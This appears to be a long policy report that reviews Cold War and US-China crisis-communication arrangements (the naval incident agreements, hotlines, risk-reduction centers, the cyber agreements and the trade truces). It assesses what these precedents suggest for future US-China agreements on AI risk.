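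Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. It restricted how crews behaved, but not the number of ships or weapons on either side. Captains had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions and keep out of the way of carriers launching or landing aircraft. They were not to aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships in mock attacks, or shine searchlights at their bridges. They also had to use agreed signals to show what they were about to do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each government promised, as a rule, three to five days' notice of activities that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol also banned mock attacks on non-military ships.

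The negotiators left one important disagreement unresolved. The Soviets wanted minimum distances between ships and aircraft, while the Americans preferred general rules of conduct. The two sides were able to sign because Moscow accepted the American position on the understanding that they could return to the issue. The historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, noted that they still disagreed 45 years later.

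After an incident, one navy could complain to the other through its naval attaché, an officer posted to the embassy. Delegations from the two navies also met once a year to review the incidents and discuss changes. The meetings got little publicity, and the American navy stamped the papers "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". Officers could admit fault much more easily there than in front of reporters. An American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s remembered a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the agreement and promising to punish him, according to another article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

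The 1980 review of the Incidents at Sea agreement went ahead despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the previous December, though some American officials wanted to postpone it. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes how Soviet ships and aircraft harassed the USS *Harlan County* in the Barents Sea in April. The Americans counted eight violations in about two weeks. A Pentagon legal adviser argued that the review was the proper place to complain about them, and that postponing it might allow Moscow to claim that the agreement needed renegotiation. The American delegation went to Moscow in May as planned, but turned down the usual lavish entertainment outside the city. This offended the Soviet officers, who pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

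### Why did the incidents become less frequent?

Within two years of the agreement coming into force, the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year, according to Pedrozo (2012). The agreement may not have caused all of this drop. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, point out that incidents had also become much less frequent in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, partly because the Americans had complained. Incidents increased again in 1970, when more than 200 Soviet vessels took part in an exercise. Talks began soon after this unusually bad period, so some improvement was likely anyway. The totals also don't show how often the two fleets met.

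Moscow had its own reasons for restraint. Its spy ships and aircraft had begun operating near the United States, where American forces could harass them in return. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders worried about their inexperienced young captains. Relations between the two governments were also improving, and both wanted agreements to sign at their 1972 summit. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation probably mattered most, though they say there is too little information to weigh the causes precisely.

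Better evidence that the agreement worked comes from the early 1980s, when relations were bad again. Navy Secretary John Lehman told reporters in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The Americans also changed their procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was defending his own navy's agreement, but he described changes that followed from specific complaints, which are hard to explain by general goodwill.

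The agreement was much less effective when a government wanted a confrontation, because captains could not follow rules against accidents if their government wanted them to take risks. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery operations, according to the Naval Historical Foundation (2016). In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there. In 2016, the United States and Russia reaffirmed the agreement after Russian aircraft repeatedly flew close to American warships, Stars and Stripes (2016) reported.

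### Able Archer and the Stockholm measures

By November 1983 the hotline had satellite circuits, and the two navies had held another cordial review. These contacts did not prevent a serious scare. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023) that Soviet leaders feared an American first strike after President Ronald Reagan announced plans for missile defence that spring. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missiles, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert.

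In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the Soviet Union misinterpreted NATO's communications as possible preparations for a real strike and raised the readiness of its own forces. Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The American president's intelligence advisers took the Soviet fear seriously in a 1990 review, but the historian Simon Miles argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders knew it was an exercise and did not expect an attack.

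If the fear was real, the existing links did nothing to remove it. Soviet leaders are not known to have used the hotline to ask about the exercise, and Washington couldn't correct a fear that Moscow had not told it about. Moscow might also have dismissed any American reassurance, since Washington could have offered it just as easily if it were false.

Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed in Stockholm in September 1986 on rules to make large military exercises in Europe less alarming. Each state had to give 42 days' notice of exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite foreign observers if more than 17,000 troops took part. A state that suspected an undeclared exercise could demand an inspection, which the other state could not refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. American officers carried out the first inspection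 on Soviet territory in August 1987.

This confidence-building measure let officers see what an exercise involved, which would have made it harder and riskier to hide an invasion force among declared troops. However, the Stockholm thresholds counted troops in the field, so they would probably not have applied to Able Archer, in which staff officers mostly sent messages. Governments can agree to observe large, visible activities and still miss the one that frightens one of them most.

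### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement, had since become a senator. In the early 1980s, he and Senator Sam Nunn proposed centers in Washington and Moscow where officials could manage nuclear incidents and discuss each side's forces and doctrine. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the two governments agreed to in September 1987 had a much narrower role, which was mainly to exchange the notices that other agreements required. American critics blamed the Reagan administration for these limits, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the Soviet delegation had insisted on them.

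The centers are useful because their work is routine. In Washington, technical staff are on duty around the clock, translate incoming messages immediately and test the line every two hours. Under a 1988 agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile, and says where the missile will be launched and where it should land. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, found no reported disruption to these notices since the agreement came into force. The notices continued after New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. In 2024, Russia notified Washington before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice did not prevent the attack, but it made the Americans less likely to mistake the launch for a nuclear strike.

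In 2000 the two governments agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would work side by side and share early-warning data. The centre never opened, because of disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest and clearly defined notification agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive ones have often failed.

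The centers can also carry unplanned messages. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States put its forces on higher alert, and its usual military link to Moscow was down. The State Department used its center to tell Russia that the alert was "not directed at Russia". This was a fairly easy case, since the reason for the alert was obvious and President Vladimir Putin had already offered help. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the centers have reduced the risk of miscalculation, but acknowledge that there is little public evidence of cause and effect.

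### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket, which Russian radar operators saw as a possible American missile from a submarine. The scientists had notified about thirty countries, including Russia. The notice went to the Russian foreign ministry but, because of an administrative failure that is still unexplained, never reached the radar crews.

Russian commanders alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had for the first time used his "little black case", the briefcase for authorising a nuclear launch. Some later writers have said this nearly started a nuclear war. James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert", according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. A history by EUCOM, the American military command in Europe, says that accounts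 differ greatly about how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the warning would probably have reached the right people if Norway had been able to send it through the risk-reduction center in Russia's defence ministry. That is plausible, but the center would still have had to pass it to the radar station. The Russians calmed down because they could track the rocket and see that it was flying away from Russia. An official dealing with an AI agent that has broken into a power grid may not have such clear evidence.

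### Does agreement need a Cuban crisis?

McGuire argues that Chinese leaders are less likely to accept serious limits on AI because they have had no experience comparable to the Cuban missile crisis. In his account, American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the crisis, and the fear it caused taught leaders on both sides to take responsibility for preventing a catastrophe. Within nine months, they had agreed on the hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

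The dates partly support him, but the idea of a hotline predated the crisis. Thomas Schelling had helped to propose one in 1958, and both governments had put forward drafts before October 1962, though it took the crisis to make them finish the work. The naval agreement grew out of years of dangerous encounters, none of them nearly as serious as the Cuban crisis. A series of small AI accidents might therefore be enough to produce modest rules, even if agreement on strict limits would need a much bigger shock.

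China has also had a nuclear crisis, though with Moscow. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. Soviet Premier Kosygin tried to telephone China's leaders during the fighting, but the Chinese operator refused to connect him. He met Premier Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and border talks followed. China's leaders left Beijing that autumn for fear of a Soviet nuclear attack, but the experience didn't lead them to seek the kind of arms control that Washington and Moscow developed.

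### Arms control as a tool of the stronger side

Many Chinese strategists see arms control as a way for the stronger country to preserve its lead. McGuire cites leading Chinese military writers who call it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. On this view, a weaker country makes its weakness permanent by accepting limits and shows its rival where it is vulnerable by accepting inspections. Beijing has declined nuclear talks, arguing that it has far fewer weapons than the United States or Russia.

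China also objects to measures that don't limit weapons. Alberque and colleagues suggest Beijing fears that launch notices would tell American intelligence when to watch Chinese tests, and that safety arrangements might make American forces bolder near China. A country that relies on the risk of collision to keep foreign warships away would lose some of that deterrence if encounters became safer. Beijing's arms-control policy paper of November 2025 condemned "the hypocritical approach of inciting confrontation and creating crises" while calling for lower nuclear risks.

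The Soviet record gives China some reason to reconsider its objections. The Soviet Union had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States when the hotline was set up in 1963, but the hotline did not stop it from catching up. The naval agreement also gave Soviet merchant ships some protection, and perhaps gave the weaker Soviet navy prestige as the American navy's equal. These examples answer the objection to limits better than the objection about intelligence, because each leader could choose what to reveal over the hotline, which inspections don't allow.

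China has also accepted such measures with other countries. Agreements with Russia and three Central Asian states in 1996 and 1997 reduced forces within 100 kilometres of the border and provided for exchanges of military data and four inspections a year. In 2009, China and Russia agreed to notify each other of missile launches. China's objection therefore seems to depend on the partner and on what Beijing expects to gain.

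China's recent conduct towards the United States is mixed. It told Washington in advance about an intercontinental missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, but reportedly gave little notice of a submarine-launched test in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, Xi, Trump and Putin promised that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The promise is a significant change for China, which had stayed out of such talks, but the dialogue has not yet begun.

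### Where AI differs

Private companies develop most frontier AI models, whereas the Soviet and American governments owned the warships and missiles covered by their agreements. The Soviet admiral could promise to punish his pilot because the pilot served in the Soviet forces. An American official who promised that a company's AI agent would stay out of Chinese networks would be making a promise on behalf of engineers the government does not employ. The 1973 naval protocol offers little guidance on such promises about private companies, because it protected merchant ships from the two navies and did not make merchant captains responsible to the other side.

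AI models are much harder to count than missiles. Satellites can often see a missile's silo or detect its launch, but someone can copy a model onto another computer in hours without changing anything a satellite could see. A treaty capping the number of dangerous models would therefore be hard to check. The Incidents at Sea Agreement is a better precedent than the treaties on nuclear arsenals, because it regulated conduct and needed no count of ships. Two governments could similarly agree not to let AI agents probe each other's hospitals or nuclear command systems, and to review suspected breaches once a year.

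Such a review would depend on knowing who was responsible. Warships fly flags, and the officers who complained about an incident had usually watched it happen. An AI intrusion may pass through computers in several countries, and investigators may never learn whether anyone ordered it. The closest evidence comes from cyber incidents, which the American risk-reduction center has also handled. Gottemoeller and Zhukov published figures from the center's director showing about 12,900 messages under New START from 2017 to 2022, but only 26 about cybersecurity. The two counts are not directly comparable, because New START required notices of many routine events, but governments did not often report cyber incidents even with a line available.

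AI also changes faster than diplomats usually work. The 1988 rules for notifying missile launches still make sense because a long-range missile launch is much the same event today. McGuire estimates that the capability of AI models doubles every four months. At that rate, it would have doubled about six times in the roughly two years the superpowers took to add a fax link to the hotline. An AI agreement that listed particular models or tests could be out of date before officials had finished setting it up. Negotiators could instead define incidents by the harm they cause, such as damage to a power grid, and leave the technical details to regular meetings.

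China's belief that it is behind makes limits on AI harder to negotiate than limits were in 1972. By then the Soviet Union had largely caught up in nuclear forces, and both navies had spy ships they wanted to protect. Beijing could reasonably see a freeze on AI as a way to keep it in second place. Countries don't need to be as evenly matched to agree on a contact line, as the 1963 hotline showed. An American AI agent can damage a Chinese network whichever country has the better models, and Beijing would want to know how to stop it.

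## How have earlier crisis channels between Washington and Beijing fared?

Since 1998 the American and Chinese governments have agreed on about a dozen ways to prevent or manage crises, including a line between the presidents, a telephone link between the defence ministries and several series of talks. Some lapsed after a single meeting. China suspended others in protest and later revived most of them. In *Improving Risk Reduction and Crisis Management in US-China Relations*, Doshi (2020) judged that most of the arrangements were substantially weaker than the American-Soviet ones they were modelled on.

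### The maritime agreement of 1998

The U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It only commits the two militaries to consult and, unlike the Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow, contains no rules for crews. An admiral or general from each side leads a delegation to a yearly meeting of two or three days, which the countries take turns hosting. Specialists study particular problems in working groups. Both sides must approve the agenda, and they keep the details of their discussions confidential. Either can leave the agreement with three months' notice.

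The yearly maritime safety meeting has not always taken place. The April 2002 session in Shanghai was only the third, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002). In December 2020 the Chinese delegation stayed away after a dispute over the agenda. The American commander in the region called this proof that China does not honour its agreements, while a Chinese analyst said the Americans had refused every Chinese request beforehand. The two sides met by video a year later, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2021). China cancelled the talks in August 2022, and they resumed in Honolulu in April 2024.

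The military maritime talks have continued since then, most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, where the two sides agreed on topics for 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). The session opened two days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

In November 2014 the two governments added the Rules of Behaviour, a memorandum that asks crews to communicate, keep a safe distance and avoid reckless manoeuvres or simulated attacks. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) explains why the memorandum is weak. It is not binding, and a "safe" distance depends on the weather, traffic and the crew's skill. An annex asks military pilots to follow international procedures only as far as their mission allows. Experts from both countries agree that the rules do not apply in territorial seas,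 but the two governments disagree about where China has a territorial sea. They therefore disagree about whether the rules cover some of the most dangerous encounters.

The two countries have had no major military collision since 2001, which International Crisis Group partly credits to the agreement and similar arrangements. Some experts believe these arrangements have made encounters more professional, partly by familiarising Chinese forces with international practice, though this is hard to measure. The meetings have done little to define a safe encounter, because delegates often spend the time arguing about whether to discuss the American military presence near China. In 2005 the two sides created a separate dialogue for such policy questions, but the argument continued.

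### The EP-3 collision

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

The maritime agreement was then three years old, and the presidents had had a secure telephone line since 1998, but neither helped much. Chinese officials left most of the American embassy's calls unanswered for about 12 hours, and those who picked up had nothing to say. Pacific Forum's *Another "hotline" with China isn't the answer* puts the silence at 24 hours. Michael Green, who worked on Asia at the White House at the time, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach China's president, Jiang Zemin. International Crisis Group says neither side used the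 presidential hotline, so Bush may have tried other routes.

Early public statements by both governments added to the problem of Chinese silence. The American military command in the Pacific announced the collision before officials knew all the facts, which the Chinese scholar Wu Xinbo argues made quiet diplomacy impossible for Beijing. China publicly blamed the United States and demanded an apology at about the time the two sides first met. Before comparing accounts of what happened, both governments had taken positions that were hard to abandon.

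Jiang had also been slow to talk in May 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He took about a week to accept a call from President Bill Clinton. Clinton apologised and said the bombing was an accident, which many people in China still don't believe. The line had worked better a year earlier, when neither president was accusing the other of anything and Clinton asked Jiang to help dissuade Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

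### The Defense Telephone Link

The two defence ministries agreed on a direct link in February 2008 and added video in 2015. Officials have to arrange calls in advance, and an office of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, has to approve American requests. According to International Crisis Group, each side should request a call 48 hours in advance and answer a request within 24 hours. AP reported that the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, but that nothing prevents senior officials from talking immediately.

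David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told AP that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen". The two sides still gradually used the link more. The Pentagon counted two high-level calls in 2017 and seven in 2020.

The link was most useful in the autumn of 2020, when officials in Beijing feared that the United States would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea's Spratly Islands shortly before the American presidential election. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that participants in unofficial talks told the Pentagon about this fear. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, and Chad Sbragia, a defence official, then called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming.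 Sbragia recalled that the Chinese described the information as extremely important. But he was recounting his own success, and a government planning an attack would have said the same, so the calls may have mattered less than the fact that no attack followed. Still, this is the clearest known case of an American-Chinese channel addressing one side's worst-case fear before it caused harm.

The best-known failure came in early 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. American officials said it was spying, and China said it was a civilian weather balloon. Senior American diplomats asked Beijing about it while it was still in the air. Beijing at first did not respond and then gave information slowly, according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore. If the balloon had strayed by accident, that was the time to explain, and the same would be true if an AI agent escaped.

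An American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, but Wei refused. Global Times (2023) reported that Wei's ministry objected to the use of force against a civilian airship and said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Freeman and McFarland attribute the difference between 2020 and 2023 to what Beijing needed to know. In 2020 Chinese leaders thought an American attack might be close and wanted to hear what Washington intended. In 2023 the United States had already shot down the balloon, so Wei had little to learn from Austin, and taking the call might have seemed like accepting the shootdown.

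### The talks that China stopped in 2022 and 2024

On 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi left Taiwan, China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures (*The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy and the meetings under the maritime agreement, and suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal immigration, criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs. During the visit, Austin and Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

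Most of these subjects had nothing to do with Taiwan. Shattuck (2026) argues in *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* that Beijing expected the cancellations to hurt the United States more than China. The Biden administration particularly wanted Chinese help with fentanyl and climate change.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2022 to resume some of the dialogues, but Secretary of State Antony Blinken then cancelled a visit to Beijing over the Chinese balloon. The military talks resumed only after the Woodside summit in November 2023. The countries' top officers spoke that December, the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, and the maritime talks followed in April. The regional commanders did not speak until September 2024, more than two years after China had cancelled their talks.

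On 17 July 2024 China suspended another dialogue, on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023. This time China did not suspend the newly restored military talks. Beijing had apparently become more selective in its protests, and it gave up talks it had never wanted much. Biden and Xi still issued their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima four months later.

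Other channels lapsed after one meeting. In 2017 the two militaries set up a dialogue between their joint staffs, but Beijing cancelled the second meeting in 2018 because Washington had imposed sanctions on the Chinese military for buying Russian weapons. A working group on crisis communications met once, in 2020.

Washington has interrupted contact too. It suspended military relations in 1989 after the Tiananmen crackdown (Kan, 2014, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). The two countries' defence chiefs did not speak between August 2020 and April 2022, partly because Washington insisted that US defence secretary Lloyd Austin talk to a more senior general than Wei Fenghe, China's defence minister. Beijing had already proposed a call with Wei and took this as disrespect.

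### Cyber talks, the nearest precedent for AI

Talks about hacking faced many of the difficulties that AI talks face now, including doubt about who was responsible for an intrusion and reliance on private companies for evidence.

The two governments set up a working group on cybersecurity in 2013. That February, the American security company Mandiant had traced years of theft from companies to a unit of the Chinese military. Then Edward Snowden leaked documents about American hacking, which weakened Washington's position. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five officers from the unit Mandiant had named, and China suspended the working group less than a year after its first meeting.

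President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against foreign hackers in April 2015, and that September newspapers reported that his administration might use sanctions against China. On 25 September, during a state visit, Xi agreed with Obama that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to hold ministerial talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline for it.

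The best public data on what followed come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye. The company studied 72 groups of hackers that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them into American networks. FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

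The decline in intrusions began in mid-2014, soon after the indictment and more than a year before the agreement. The working group was not meeting at the time. Intrusions fell sharply again in the summer of 2015, before Xi's visit, perhaps because Beijing wanted to avoid embarrassment during the trip. The agreement therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped keep intrusions low afterwards.

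FireEye attributes the change to American pressure, public exposure, and Xi's efforts to centralise control of military hacking and punish officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become head of FireEye, emphasised the embarrassment caused by his own company's report. The timing fits both American pressure and Xi's reforms, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say which mattered more.

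FireEye's figures are also limited because the company could see only part of the world's networks and its data could not be used to distinguish hackers who had stopped from those who had become better at hiding. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Some looked for navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so even a clear case of theft might not prove a breach of the promise.

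American officials were cautiously positive at first, but by November 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies for China's security ministry. The two governments had reorganised their ministerial talks in 2017 and then held them only once. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) found that Chinese state hacking had become stealthier and better coordinated over the previous five years. That makes it harder to tell how much of the earlier fall was due to restraint.

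Kimmel calls the 2015 agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on judging a hacker's intent and neither government trusted the other to do so. It also did not cover the hacking that later worried Washington most. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a conflict. The two governments could likewise make and keep a narrow promise about AI while more dangerous conduct continued outside it.

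### Do safety channels encourage risk-taking?

Many Chinese officials and scholars fear that crisis channels make American forces bolder, an objection that Freeman and McFarland call "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft often operate close to China, while Chinese forces seldom operate close to the United States, so safer encounters mostly benefit the Americans. A Chinese analyst told International Crisis Group that it would be safe if the Americans didn't come.

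Some Chinese writers add that the balance of power makes the Cold War a poor model. Hu Bo of Peking University points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, and argues that a weaker China cannot be as open about managing crises.

Chinese officials also treat suspending talks as a proper form of protest. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese general, described cancelling meetings as "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". If Chinese officers kept holding friendly meetings after an American step on Taiwan, Washington might conclude that the step had no consequences.

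The Americans reply that their patrols are legal under the law of the sea and that dangerous Chinese flying and sailing cause the risk. They say the two militaries created the maritime talks so officers could discuss safety separately from larger disputes, which the governments have other forums to discuss. Suspending the talks ends contact when tension is high and an accident would be hardest to contain.

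The Chinese objection is coherent, but there is little sign that danger keeps American forces away. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky interceptions of American planes in two years, more than in the previous decade. The maritime talks were suspended for over half of that period, but the Americans kept flying, so China gained little from either the danger or the suspension. The suspension did not cause all of the interceptions, because they had begun before it.

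China's interests may also be changing. Its navy now operates more often near other Asian countries, where predictable encounters would protect Chinese crews as well. In *Safety Valve Needed for Crisis Management*, Zhang (2025), a researcher at a Chinese government think tank, called on both countries to improve their crisis mechanisms. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said regular maritime talks could reduce miscalculation.

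The objection is weaker for AI than for patrols, because Chinese and American AI agents can each reach the other country's networks. But a government that expected its rival to accept an accident notice might test its agents less carefully, and the country that released more agents would benefit most from having accidents forgiven.

### Why Chinese answers are slow

Chinese officials might not be allowed to answer an American call, even if they wanted to. According to Pacific Forum, senior Chinese officers can speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after Communist Party leaders have approved what they will say. Junior officials who talked to a foreign government on their own could be accused of being under foreign influence. Victor Cha, an Asia specialist at CSIS, told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody in the Chinese military wants to take bad news to the top. The leaders may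 therefore learn of a problem late and then need several days to agree on a response.

Some officials may also see making the first call as an admission of responsibility, International Crisis Group notes, and so expect the side at fault to make it. If each government thinks the other is at fault, each will wait for the other to call.

A government that is slow to explain an incident can look guilty. In an unofficial exercise in 2020, Chinese and American experts played out a scenario in which Chinese forces had shot down an American surveillance plane during a live-fire drill. The organisers told only the Chinese team that it was an accident. In the first call, the Chinese team gave few details because its members assumed the Americans already knew the cause. The Americans suspected them of hiding something and began to wonder whether the shooting had been deliberate. The Chinese players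 said it was an accident only when the Americans asked.

This exercise is small, but it bears on the earlier calculation in which silence made an attack look more likely. If Beijing normally needs a day or more to decide what to say, its silence in the first few hours should hardly change an American estimate of the chance of an attack. Chinese experts have told International Crisis Group that Beijing would pick up the phone in a "real crisis". The 2020 calls offer some support for this, though the Americans were calling to calm a fear that Beijing already had.

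### What predicts whether a channel survives?

Godek and Elmgren name regular meetings, a narrow subject and value to both sides as the conditions for lasting talks. Distance from disputes over Taiwan is an obvious fourth condition. The record is too short to test these conditions statistically, and they overlap, since governments tend to meet regularly when they value the meetings.

| Channel | Narrow subject | Regular meetings | Value to Beijing | Hit by a Taiwan dispute | Outcome |
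|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime talks (1998) | Yes | Yes, with gaps | Moderate | Yes, in 2022 | Resumed after 20 months |
| Defense Telephone Link (2008) | Partly | No | High only when it needs information | Yes, in 2022 | Still exists, often unused in a crisis |
| Cyber working group (2013) | Yes | Intended | Low | No | Suspended within a year |
| Commercial theft agreement (2015) | Yes | For about two years | High under threat of sanctions | No | Eroded by 2018 |
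| Joint staff dialogue (2017) | No | No | Low | No | Met once |
| Nuclear talks (2023) | Partly | No | Low | Yes, in 2024 | Suspended after one round |

Limiting talks to a narrow subject does little to protect them during a quarrel. China cancelled the maritime meetings and the much broader defence policy talks in the same announcement, and the cyber working group lasted less than a year. The defence policy talks also resumed three months before the maritime ones, though narrow talks may be easier to restart because officers can discuss collisions without first settling anything else.

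Regular meetings mainly help a channel recover after a disruption. After the Woodside summit, the two navies had an established format and people who knew how to use it. The joint staff dialogue had met only once before it ran into trouble, and nobody revived it.

Whether these channels worked has depended mostly on whether both sides found them useful. The telephone link had much the same rules in 2020 and 2023, but Beijing wanted to hear the American message only in 2020. The promise about commercial theft seems to have held best while China had sanctions to avoid. In 2024, Beijing kept the military talks but gave up the nuclear ones.

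Talks on subjects far from Taiwan are less protected than they might seem, as the climate talks showed in 2022. Channels have also failed over a bombed embassy, indicted hackers and Russian weapons. The ambassadors' talks in Geneva and Warsaw dealt largely with Taiwan, yet they lasted from 1955 to 1970. Freeman and McFarland say the talks may have been little more than "structured shouting matches" but are credited with lowering the risk of war more than once. The talks were discreet, and the two governments had no other regular way to communicate.

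Shattuck warned in August 2026 that the AI talks were at immense risk, because the Trump administration wanted them and Beijing could suspend them over Taiwan. Including them in the trade consultations may offer some protection. China's eight countermeasures of 2022 did not include trade, and China would now lose a chance of lower tariffs if it walked out. But Beijing could cancel a separate meeting of AI specialists while continuing the tariff negotiations.

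## What happens to trust when talks and technology restrictions run side by side?

American and Chinese negotiators have often met within days or weeks of a new restriction on technology. Unlike a crisis over Taiwan, such a restriction often comes from a ministry staffed by the negotiators' colleagues. The other side then has to decide whether the negotiators misled it or never promised that their government would hold back.

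### The Geneva truce and Huawei's chips

On 12 May 2025, a year after their AI meeting in Geneva, the two governments ended a weekend of trade talks there with a 90-day truce. American tariffs fell from 145% to 30% and Chinese ones from 125% to 10%. China also promised to suspend or remove the other countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials took these to include new licensing rules for rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles.

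The next day the U.S. Commerce Department issued guidance saying that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export controls, on the grounds that Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The department soon dropped that phrase but kept the guidance. In Washington's view, the guidance explained existing law, and the truce had not mentioned chips. China's Commerce Ministry said the guidance undermined what the two sides had agreed in Geneva, and warned that anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law.

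The Americans, meanwhile, complained that Chinese licences for rare earths were arriving far too slowly. In late May Washington halted sales of chip-design software and some jet-engine parts. Trump accused China of violating the agreement, and Beijing replied that the United States had broken it. The presidents spoke by telephone on 5 June, and negotiators repaired the truce in London the following week. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether officials held up the licences because of Huawei or whether a new licensing system was slow.

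### Madrid, rare earths and Busan

The pattern repeated in the autumn. Negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September 2025 and agreed on the outline of a deal over the video app TikTok. Two weeks later, the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on the list. The rule was meant to stop listed firms from buying through subsidiaries, and it immediately covered thousands of Chinese companies.

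On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths that also covered foreign manufacturers. They would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Chinese officials said that Washington had introduced a series of restrictions since the Madrid talks and had spoiled the atmosphere for negotiations. Jamieson Greer, the U.S. trade representative, called the Chinese controls a power grab over global supply chains.

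Greer said Beijing had given Washington no notice of the controls, while China's Commerce Ministry said it had informed the relevant countries beforehand. Controls this elaborate probably took longer than ten days to write, so Beijing may have prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to use them.

Trump and Xi settled the quarrel in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended its ownership rule and Beijing suspended its October controls, both for a year. American officials refuse to bargain over export controls in the AI talks, but in Busan they suspended one in return for a Chinese concession.

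### Accusations about models in 2026

Four weeks after the Beijing summit of May 2026, the United States restricted foreign access to two American models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe how this came about. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Mythos could find unknown flaws in software. The company did not release Mythos to the public but shared it with selected organisations so they could repair their systems. This group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

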